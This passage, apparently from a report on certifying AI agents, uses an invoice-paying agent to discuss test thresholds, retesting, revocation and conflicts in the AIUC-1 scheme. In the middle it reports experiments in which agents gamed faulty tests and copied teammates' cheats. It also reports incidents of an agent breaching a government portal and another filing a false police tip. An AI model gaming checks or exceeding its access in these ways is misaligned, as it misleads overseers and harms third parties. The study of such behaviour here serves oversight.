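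The verdicts are much weaker, because an agent can break a safety property in 5% of its scenarios and still be Approved, even though these properties are supposed to hold in every run. In the pilot, each set had 30 scenarios, so an agent could fail one and pass, even if the failure was a payment to a fraudster. With one failure in 30, the agent's true failure rate on such scenarios could be as high as 15% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). A better rule would set a separate pass mark for each harm and allow no observed breach of a safety property.

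The pilot also does not show that the two thresholds separate safe agents from unsafe ones. The thresholds are illustrative, nobody has compared them with incidents in real use, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. The proposed method of writing scenarios covered 48.3% of the legal requirements on a checklist, but the certificate requires 95%. When the researchers ran the method's scenarios against agents with planted faults, the scenarios caught 40% of the faults. Scenarios written by other models caught 51% and 56%.

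The gate that would block a rejected agent is so far only a design. Thanh Luong Tuan, the lead author, founded the company that develops the platform and acknowledges that he designed both the platform's rulebook and the checklist used to judge it. The envelope is worth adopting now, but certifiers should place little trust in the word "Approved" until someone independent has tested what it predicts.

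### Persuasive cases and trade secrets

Critics of safety cases object that people write them to persuade. A team that sets out to argue that its product is safe will look for supporting evidence and may stop when it has enough. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, published in 2009, found that the team that wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".

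Defenders reply that this is a reason to examine cases properly, not to abandon them. A careful reader could have found the unfinished hazards, whereas gaps behind a bare score are hidden from the reader. For the invoice agent, the certifier could appoint a second team to argue that the company will lose more than $50,000, and reward it for every sub-claim it refutes. The certifier should also choose its own samples and measures. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 auditor to verify most or all of a safety case, which should expose favourable results that a company has picked out. Such checks guard well against wishful thinking, but Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit at that level can't rule out sophisticated fraud. Defenders also assume that the examiner can afford to say no, which depends partly on who pays.

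Vendors object that deep access exposes trade secrets. Weights, prompts and training data may be most of what a vendor owns, and an auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas between them. A published case would also help fraudsters, who could learn from it that sign-off starts at $5,000.

Other industries manage the risk of showing confidential records to outsiders. Before a merger, companies let selected outsiders study such records in "clean rooms", isolated environments that the records don't leave. Those outsiders take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest clean rooms for AI audits too, along with working on the company's premises, monitoring devices, dividing the work among separate auditors, and penalizing leaks. The company's board would get the full report and the public a shortened one. Anthropic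 and the UK's AISI have also tried a system that uses secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

None of this removes the risk, and a vendor may still refuse to share evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, unless the company has a good reason. For the invoice agent, the certifier would treat a sub-claim as unsupported if the vendor withheld the evidence for it. Checking the first four sub-claims requires few of the vendor's secrets, because the gateway, the account list and the call records belong to the company that uses the agent. Checking a claim about leaked e-mail would require far more access to the vendor's model and prompts.

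## Keeping a certificate true: updates, new settings and withdrawal

Suppose the certifier certifies the invoice agent in March. Its findings concern the agent as it ran that month, under the test conditions. By June the vendor may have replaced the model, and the company may have rewritten the instructions, connected a new tool and taken on 300 foreign suppliers. The certificate is still correct about the March agent, but it may be poor evidence about the agent that now pays the invoices.

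*How to Count AIs* points out that a single agent is often a group of running copies based on more than one model. If the invoice agent uses one model to read scans and another to decide on payments, the certificate has to name both, and replacing either one creates a new configuration.

### Changes between versions

A new version can be safer or more dangerous than the old one. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, attempted attacks were much rarer with Claude Mythos 5.1 than with Mythos 5, but more common with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.5. A certifier therefore can't assume that one version's result holds for the next.

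Those models at least had different names. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how providers test updates to products already on sale by sending some users' requests to the new version and comparing the results. If a hosted model's vendor did this without asking, the invoice agent could make two payments on the same afternoon using different models.

### The same agent in new company

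A change in an agent's surroundings can also change its behaviour, even if its files stay the same. For example, the invoice agent may start receiving invoices in Turkish or working alongside other agents, or a gang may begin to target the company.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how the work of other agents affects whether an agent follows its rules. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6-luna.

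Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that test's input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups, so no hash or signature would have revealed the difference.

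Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

The habit could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although that problem had an empty record. The rate was 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Clearing an agent's working memory may therefore remove most of the effect.

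Cheating also spread without any "accepted" labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These rates may not apply to payments. Every task was a programming problem that no honest code could pass, so a teammate's cheat supplied a working method as well as a bad example. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Even if those trials were independent, its true rate of failing to report the test could be as high as 3.5%.

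Still, the result shows a gap in a certificate based on testing one agent alone. Suppose the company runs five copies of the invoice agent with a shared notes file. One copy splits a $30,000 invoice into three payments, the bank accepts them, and the copy records in the file that this worked. The certifier's March test covered one agent with an empty notes file, so it is very weak evidence of what the other four copies will do when they read the note.

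The certificate should therefore list "works alone, with no shared records" among its operating conditions. To certify a team of copies that share notes, the certifier can add a breach marked as accepted to those notes and count how many copies repeat it. The certifier can also test whether a warning from an honest copy reduces cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as already accepted.

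### When to test again

A certifier can't repeat everything after every change, so it needs a rule that it can apply before it knows the results. One possible rule has three levels:

- A full retest, which repeats all the tests of the agent's behaviour, if the change could affect the model's decisions in general.
- A partial retest, if the change affects only a particular task, source of material or limit. The certifier repeats the tests for the claims that depend on it.
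- No retest, if the certifier has already tested the range within which the change falls, or if the change affects neither what the model receives nor what its outputs can do.

If the operator can't show that a lower level is enough, the certifier uses the higher one.

| What changes | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | The vendor moves to a newer model | Full |
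| Instructions | A new sentence asks the agent to clear urgent invoices first | Full |
| Other agents | A second agent shares the notes file | Full, with shared notes |
| Tools | The agent can now open web links | Partial: attacks through web pages, and leaks |
| Permissions | The cap rises from $10,000 to $50,000 | Partial: attacks and the limit on losses |
| Data | Invoices arrive through a new scanning service | Partial: reliability on scans |
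| Users | 300 foreign suppliers join | Partial: their languages and layouts |
| Memory | The agent stores another month of e-mail | None, if the certifier tested it with a full memory |

A single new sentence can justify a full retest. Vaid traced much of the cheating in new teams to one sentence telling agents that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When there was no teammates' work to copy, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with the sentence and in 4 of 68 without it. The agents with the sentence worked alone and those without it worked in teams, but agents that worked alone without the sentence also rarely cheated. The sentence doesn't permit cheating, and a certifier who read it would probably have thought it harmless.

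A full retest is expensive mainly because it takes ten skilled attackers two weeks. A program can repeat the 1,600 reliability runs and the known attacks at little cost. After a small change to the instructions, the certifier could run the automated tests first and bring in the attackers only if the results change, provided the certificate gives the date of the last human attack test.

Tighter limits can need testing too. If the company lowers the payment cap to $5,000, the agent may react to refused payments by splitting more invoices.

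A safety case can reduce the work after a model update, because the parts that don't depend on the model still hold. The $50,000 limit on losses rests mainly on the gateway's code, the bank's arrangements and two employees' phone calls, none of which depends on the model. The certifier has to test the new model's conduct. It also has to repeat its attempts to make the agent change the account list, because a more capable model may find a way that the old one missed.

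### The EU's "substantial modification"

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it reaches the market. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that this means a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

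The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Systems that keep learning in use don't need one for changes that the provider determined in advance and the original assessment covered. When a new assessment is needed, the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the modification doesn't affect.

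These rules don't apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial.

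The invoice agent would probably be outside the rules anyway. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives sorting CVs and scoring credit as examples of high-risk uses, but not paying invoices. If the company began using the agent to choose which applicants to hire, the new purpose would probably bring the agent under the Act, and the company would take on the provider's duties.

The Act's test doesn't count a foreseen change as substantial, which gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor might describe the invoice agent as running on "any current model from our supplier" and argue that no model update needs a new examination. Certifiers should avoid this weakness by exempting a planned change only if they have tested its whole range.

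Updating one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms after surgery. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its scores, so the alarms become less reliable. The invoice agent would have the same problem if it relied on an outside service's fraud scores and that service changed its scale.

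The effects of many small updates can add up. Suppose each update makes the invoice agent 5% more likely to pay a forgery, starting from the 0.5% it paid in March. The certifier would need to test each version on about a million forgeries to have an 80% chance of noticing one such step, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. After 20 updates, the rate would be 2.65 times the original (1.05²⁰), and about 1,600 forgeries for each version would be enough to notice the difference with the same reliability. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with the one it certified, not with the previous one.

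Schnurr, whose paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the EU rule. But he suggests a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, which he acknowledges would add to companies' costs.

### From a failure to a refused payment

If a certified agent turns out to be unsafe, the certifier can revoke its certificate, or withdraw it before it expires. A revocation protects a relying party only after five steps.

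1. **Detection.** Somebody notices the failure, perhaps when a real supplier asks for money that went to a fraudster.
2. **Report.** That person tells the certifier and sends the evidence.
3. **Decision.** The certifier decides whether the failure undermines the safety claim. It can suspend the certificate while it investigates.
4. **Publication.** The certifier signs a notice of withdrawal, and the registry marks the agent's entry as revoked.
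5. **Check.** The bank looks up the agent's status before the next payment and refuses it.

If the agent makes v payments a day, the number that go through between the failure and the first refusal is

N = v × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)

where each t is the length of one step in days. Suppose detection takes 60 days and the bank relies on a stored copy of the agent's status for 7 days. Even if the other three steps take no time, 2,000 × 67 = 134,000 payments go through. Most of them are probably legitimate. But if the fault sends one payment in 1,000 to a fraudster, about 134 are not.

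The last delay occurs in the resolver, which in Zhang and colleagues' design searches its own copy of the registries' entries. Searching a copy is largely why it answers in 25 milliseconds on average, but a revocation has no effect on its answers until it updates that copy.

Cutting the 7 days to an hour would stop nearly 14,000 payments, while halving the detection time would stop 60,000. But the payments in those last 7 days may be the most dangerous, because fraudsters can learn from the published notice that the agent has a weakness. The certifier can publish the withdrawal immediately and hold back the details. The bank can check the certificate's current status before each payment and hold the payment if it gets no answer, since a supplier can usually wait an hour.

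Sixty days is not a pessimistic assumption for detection. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September, and its *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents a minister released to parliament. The last column shows how many payments the invoice agent would make in the same time.

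| Stage | Dates | Days | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 | 108,000 |
| From that record to an e-mail to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 | 58,000 |
| From the e-mail to the agency's confirmation of the weakness | September 10 to 15 | 5 | 10,000 |

OpenAI may have found the breach before August 12, so detection took at most 54 days and reporting at least 29. The company discovered it while reviewing billions of past runs and found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its e-mail went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the e-mail.

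A second case took about as long to detect and report. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

When agents share records, revoking one agent's certificate may not be enough. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after an audit had reversed the decision to accept it, so the company should also remove the bad example from the shared notes and have the certifier examine the agents that read it.

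### Who has to report

A certifier can't act on an incident it never hears about. The company that runs the invoice agent has the logs, the bank has a list of refused payments, and a cheated supplier knows its money is missing. The model's developer knows when the model has changed. They may have no legal duty to tell the certifier.

Laws in this area mostly concern reports to parties other than certifiers. Schnurr finds that the AI Act doesn't appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider. After the Medicare breach, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Australia also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not quickly telling the government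 about cybersecurity incidents, but a certifier might still learn of an incident only from the news.

So the duty to report has to come from the contract behind the certificate. The contract can require the operator to report any listed harm within, say, 24 hours, and any configuration change before it takes effect. It should also require reports of near misses, such as payments to unlisted accounts that the gateway blocked. The certifier needs an address that somebody reads every day, and the registry should accept a withdrawal notice signed by the certifier even if the operator doesn't consent.

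An operator that expects to lose its certificate has a reason to stay silent. Suppose losing it would cost the operator $200,000 in business, and hidden incidents come to light a quarter of the time. An operator that considers only money will report the incident if

$200,000 < 0.25 × (total cost of being caught hiding it)

so being caught has to cost more than $800,000. A certifier can rarely impose that much. It can make honesty cheaper by suspending only the affected task, for example payments to new suppliers. If a report then costs the operator $20,000, a total cost above $80,000 is enough. The certifier should also take reports directly from banks and suppliers, which makes hiding an incident riskier.

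### Expiry, retests and monitoring

Revocation depends on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it. Expiry dates and scheduled tests don't depend on this, and monitoring makes it more likely that somebody notices. The table compares these measures for a lasting fault that appears at a random time. The labour figures are based on ten attackers working for two weeks per test, and one clerk monitoring 20 payments a day for six minutes each.

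| | Skilled or clerical labour per year | Average delay before the fault comes to light | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month expiry with a test at renewal | 20 person-weeks | 6 months, or 365,000 payments | Anything that happens during the term |
| Test every three months | 80 person-weeks | 45 days, or 90,000 payments | New attacks between tests, and faults outside the test material |
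| Daily check of 1% of payments | About 18 person-weeks | 50 days, or 100,000 payments, if one payment in 1,000 goes to a fraudster | Leaks, and frauds that look genuine to the clerk |

The delays for expiry and quarterly tests assume that a test always finds the fault. If each test has a chance c of finding it and the tests are T days apart, the average delay is

T × (1/c − 1/2)

With quarterly tests that find the fault half the time, this comes to 135 days, or 270,000 payments.

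Random checks are slow to catch fraud because fraud is rare. If one in 1,000 of the agent's 2,000 daily payments is fraudulent, a clerk who checks a random 1% sees a fraudulent one every 50 days on average. The same clerk could instead check every payment to an account whose details changed in the past month. If there are about 20 of these a day, the work takes no longer, and the clerk sees any fraud that uses "new bank details" the same day.

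Tests and monitoring miss different faults, so certifiers have good reason to combine methods, as AIUC-1 does with a 12-month term and quarterly tests.

The certifier can also make its signature expire much sooner than its findings. It might examine the agent once a year but sign a new statement of the agent's status every day, valid for 24 hours. To withdraw the certificate, it stops signing. A bank that accepts only valid statements then stops dealing with the agent within a day, so at most 2,000 payments go through in the final step instead of 14,000.

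## Today's agent certificates and the independence of their issuers

Vendors of agents similar to the invoice agent already hold certificates under AIUC-1. In November 2026, BlackLine, which makes accounting software, described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The certificate's value to a bank or supplier depends on what the examiners tested and on whether the issuer had good reason to refuse an unsafe agent.

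### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, owns the standard and launched it in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, along with the text of that month's release of the standard. The release has 51 requirements in force, in six domains.

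| Domain | Requirements | Third-party tests among them | What the domain would cover for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Keeping one customer's supplier prices from another |
| Security | 10 | 1 | Instructions planted in e-mail |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Harmful or off-topic replies to suppliers, and harms the vendor has listed |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Invented invoice details and unauthorised use of the payment tool |
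| Accountability | 15 | 0 | A plan for costly mistakes |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for an outsider to test how the agent behaves. The other 45 call for safeguards, policies, plans and records, which an auditor checks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits under the standard, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. But the two requirements in the society domain let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails.

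Some requirements are optional, including those for flagging risky outputs to a person and letting users stop the agent. A vendor "should" limit the size and rate of transactions and "may" require human approval for sensitive actions, so a certified invoice agent could pay $10,000 without anyone's approval.

Two of the six tests clearly bear on fraud. One covers prompt injection and similar attacks, and the other checks whether the agent uses its tools for unauthorised actions or to reach restricted information. The second test might still miss a payment to "new bank details", because the agent uses the right tool, within its cap, and only the recipient is wrong. The vendor can make sure such payments are tested by adding "payment to a fraudster" to its risk taxonomy, the list of harms required by the standard, because a further test covers the high-risk outputs on that list. Since the vendor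 writes the list, a relying party should ask to see it.

A certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the certified vendor Fin. Outside tests recur at least every three months, and auditors review the controls once a year. If a vendor replaces the model between outside tests, the standard requires the vendor to formally approve the change and run its own tests first, but the next outside test could be three months away.

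### How many tests a certificate needs

Published figures for the amount of testing vary widely. Some secondary accounts cite 5,000 simulations, while Sensiba refers to "thousands of adversarial prompts". BriefGlance's *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification* quotes AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as saying that the automation company UiPath put its agents through more than 2,000 evaluations. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of its product aIQ Capture.

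These figures are compatible because AIUC-1 specifies how often an outsider must test but sets no minimum number of tests. Each figure describes either one examination or a typical one. UiPath's figure covers a whole suite of agents, so it may represent fewer tests per agent than KPMG's.

Readers also learn little from the number of tests without the results. KPMG's 900 tests covered invented facts, unsafe content, prompt injection and other problems, but KPMG didn't state in its announcement how many the product passed. If 225 of them were prompt injections and none succeeded, the 3/n bound on the success rate of further attacks of the same kind would be 1 in 75.

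The requirements also set no maximum failure rate, though they call for a qualified outside tester and a record of the results and repairs. A relying party needs the report behind the certificate to find out how often an agent failed. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast with Dattani and an auditor, gives the report's length as 100 pages.

### Who tests and who audits

Schellman, the first firm accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The process usually takes four to eight weeks, about as long as a short audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

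1. **Gaps.** AIUC gathers the vendor's policies and technical documents and looks for what is missing.
2. **Repairs.** AIUC works with the vendor to fill the gaps.
3. **Tests.** AIUC attacks the agent and checks for problems such as leaked data, unsafe tool calls and invented facts.
4. **Audit.** An accredited auditor, whom the vendor has chosen, examines the evidence about the controls.
5. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

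The auditor therefore does not test the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI, the British standards and certification company, only audits operational controls. If the invoice agent's certificate relied on a BSI audit, a supplier might assume that BSI had tested the agent with forged invoices, but AIUC would have run that test.

Schellman and Sensiba differ on who helps the vendor prepare. Schellman says AIUC does this, while Schellman itself acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. Sensiba says vendors work with an accredited auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Auditors normally point out gaps, but an auditor who also designs the fix will later have to judge its own work.

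### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and STAR for AI

The invoice agent's vendor may hold other certificates, and none of the common ones measures how often an agent pays a fraudster.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages. In the first, auditors spend one or two days on documents and meetings. In the second, typically four to 12 weeks later, they check whether the system works in practice, for instance whether the organisation manages the risks it has identified. The invoice agent's vendor could pass by recording every incident, assigning each to a manager and repairing the fault on time. This would make the agent safer over the years, but it wouldn't show what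 the agent does with the next forged invoice.

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on a supplier's general controls over security and related matters, such as who can log in to its servers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. A SOC 2 audit might reveal that a server is so badly protected that a thief could take the invoice agent's signing key, but it isn't designed to find out whether the agent obeys a planted instruction.

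STAR is a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit. Cloud service providers use it to publish their security and privacy controls, and STAR for AI extends it to AI products. Some entries are based on the provider's own answers to a questionnaire and others on an outside audit, so a relying party has to check which kind it is reading.

| | What it examines | Who examines | Who approves the examiner |
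|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Particular agents and the controls around them | AIUC tests, an auditor checks controls | AIUC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | A national accreditation body, if the certificate is accredited |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls | An accounting firm | The accounting profession and its licensing authorities |
| STAR for AI | A supplier's published controls for AI | The supplier or an outside auditor, depending on the entry | Depends on the audit behind the entry |

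The last column matters because accreditation is supposed to show that an examiner is competent and impartial. To issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, Sensiba had to satisfy the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that examined its procedures and audit work. BSI holds accreditation for the same standard from American, Dutch and British bodies. For AIUC-1, both firms have approval from the standard's owner.

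The schemes also differ in who decides on certification. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, requires each certifier to keep authority over granting, refusing and suspending certificates. An AIUC-1 auditor reports on the controls, but AIUC issues the certificate.

### Reading the scope

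A certificate applies only to what its scope statement describes. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement for a fictional company, ABC Corp, whose management system governs its work as a provider of the "Debra AI Agent". The certificate would cover that management system, though a hurried reader could think it certifies Debra itself.

AIUC-1 certificates cover agents, but the vendor chooses which ones. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data belong to it. A vendor with ten agents could submit only the safest and still put the certification mark on its home page.

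In its announcement, KPMG calls itself the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve the certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, one platform that KPMG developed, but not other agents KPMG uses or recommends to clients. A similar problem can arise in registries. Since June 30, 2026, companies with both a STAR entry and an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to the entry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), even though the entry is for the whole company and the certificate is only for particular agents.

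For the invoice agent, a relying party could compare the certificate and report with a list like this one.

| Item | Too vague to use | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Our AI platform" | Invoice agent, release 4.2, with the model version and reasoning setting |
| Tools and permissions | "Approved integrations" | Reads the mailbox and order records, pays through the gateway up to $10,000 |
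| Operating conditions | "Enterprise use" | Mailbox open to outsiders, invoices in English and German, works alone |
| Harms | "Safety and security" | Payments to fraudsters, leaked e-mail, invoices split to avoid the cap |
| Result | "Passed" | Obeyed 2 of 300 planted instructions, then 0 of 300 new ones after repairs |
| Dates | "Certified 2026" | Audit in March, latest outside test in September |

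The last row matters even when the certificate is still valid. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Even a precisely scoped certificate may not cover the relying party's own agent, because a company that changes the vendor's standard instructions no longer runs the certified configuration. AIUC tells financial regulators that a provider's certificates don't show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular use properly, and that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety.

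### The insurer's argument

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and certified vendors are eligible to buy it. Its founders argue that this gives the company a reason to certify carefully, because it loses money when a certified agent causes an insured loss. Fire insurers once had a similar incentive. Faulty wiring was costing them money, so they helped finance the early electrical tests at Underwriters Laboratories, now a large safety-testing company.

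An insurer also learns from claims how the agents it certifies fail. If certified invoice agents keep paying fraudsters who pose as existing suppliers, AIUC will see this in the claims and can add that fraud to its tests. A certifier that only collects fees may never hear about such failures.

How strong the incentive is depends on how many certified vendors buy the insurance. Suppose an issuer earns $40,000 for certifying an unsafe agent and another $30,000 if the vendor buys $1 million of cover. The agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss that uses up all the cover, so the expected claim is $100,000. If s is the share of such vendors that buy insurance, the issuer's expected gain from each careless certificate is

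$40,000 + s × ($30,000 − $100,000) = $40,000 − $70,000s

If every vendor is insured, the issuer loses $30,000 on each careless certificate and should refuse to issue it. If fewer than 57% of vendors buy the insurance, careless certification is profitable. Vendors that know their agents are risky have more reason to buy insurance, which would raise the insured share and strengthen the insurer's argument.

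Reinsurance weakens the issuer's incentive to test carefully. If the issuer passes three-quarters of its premiums and losses to other insurers, it gains $22,500 from each careless certificate even when every vendor is insured. Those insurers would then have the stronger reason to demand good tests, but they don't issue the certificates.

An insurer also has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for. If the invoice agent tells one supplier another's prices and nobody finds out, nobody files a claim. An insurer can respond to a risk by excluding it from the policy instead of making the test stricter. A policy that excludes payments to fraudsters would protect AIUC's money but not the suppliers. A relying party that is reassured by the insurance should therefore find out which harms it covers, up to what amount, and who bears the loss.

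### The case against combined roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more vendors apply, and vendors are less likely to apply if many fail. Because it accredits the auditors, it could drop one for being too strict as well as for being too lax. It also helps vendors with repairs, which gives it an interest in finding that the repairs worked.

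Zeltser considers credit rating the closest precedent. Companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the fees well but the insurance less well, since a rating agency didn't have to compensate investors when a bond failed.

The interests of AIUC's partners also overlap. After KPMG was certified, it agreed to join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard. Dattani described the certification as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between the two companies. CSA, whose registry displays the AIUC-1 mark, also contributed to the standard. Such expert involvement is normal and often useful in standard-setting, but it means KPMG's membership and the mark in CSA's registry are not independent endorsements of AIUC-1.

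Using an outside auditor makes the result somewhat more independent of AIUC. Schellman, which says it was the first firm ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, has a reputation to lose in other markets. But the vendor chooses and pays the auditor and can choose another next year. The auditor also doesn't run the attacks, so it may have little to say about whether AIUC's tests were hard enough.

Owners of other standards approve assessors too. For example, the payment card industry's security council qualifies the firms that assess shops and banks against its rules. AIUC is unusual because it also performs the tests and sells the insurance. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". A relying party can learn from the disclosure that the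 conflict exists, but not how much it affects the results.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Evidence from another field suggests the effect can be very large. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

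The researchers chose 240 plants at random to continue under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched the engineers' results.

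Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was genuine, the auditors missed about seven out of eight. Many of their false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

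The most important result for agent certificates is that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. This suggests that a relying party can't judge an audit only by the firm's name or skill, because the same firm may report differently under different incentives.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants received them together. A central fund without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Gujarat's auditors also measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, which made a false reading easy to expose. AIUC's tests have no such limit. Nobody has shown that AIUC-1 auditors or testers falsify results.

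A certification scheme for agents could still copy the design. Vendors would pay into a fund, the fund would assign a tester at random, and a second laboratory would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the first tester had recorded ten failures as passes among 900 tests of the invoice agent, the repeated fifth would include at least one of the ten about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second laboratory would also need the original logs to avoid blaming an honest tester when the agent behaves differently on a repeated test.

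### Websites with paid privacy seals

Weak certification can also attract untrustworthy customers. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied websites that paid for a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals. Dubious sites gain much more from such a seal than honest, well-known shops do, so they are especially likely to apply if the issuer checks very little.

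Edelman compared a list of TRUSTe's customers with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for harmful downloads and for spam sent to people who signed up. In the original 2006 comparison, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of other popular sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A shopper who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

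The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. Also, TRUSTe certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of misconduct. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, a competitor with stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests that the problem with TRUSTe's seal came from lax checking and not from seals as such.

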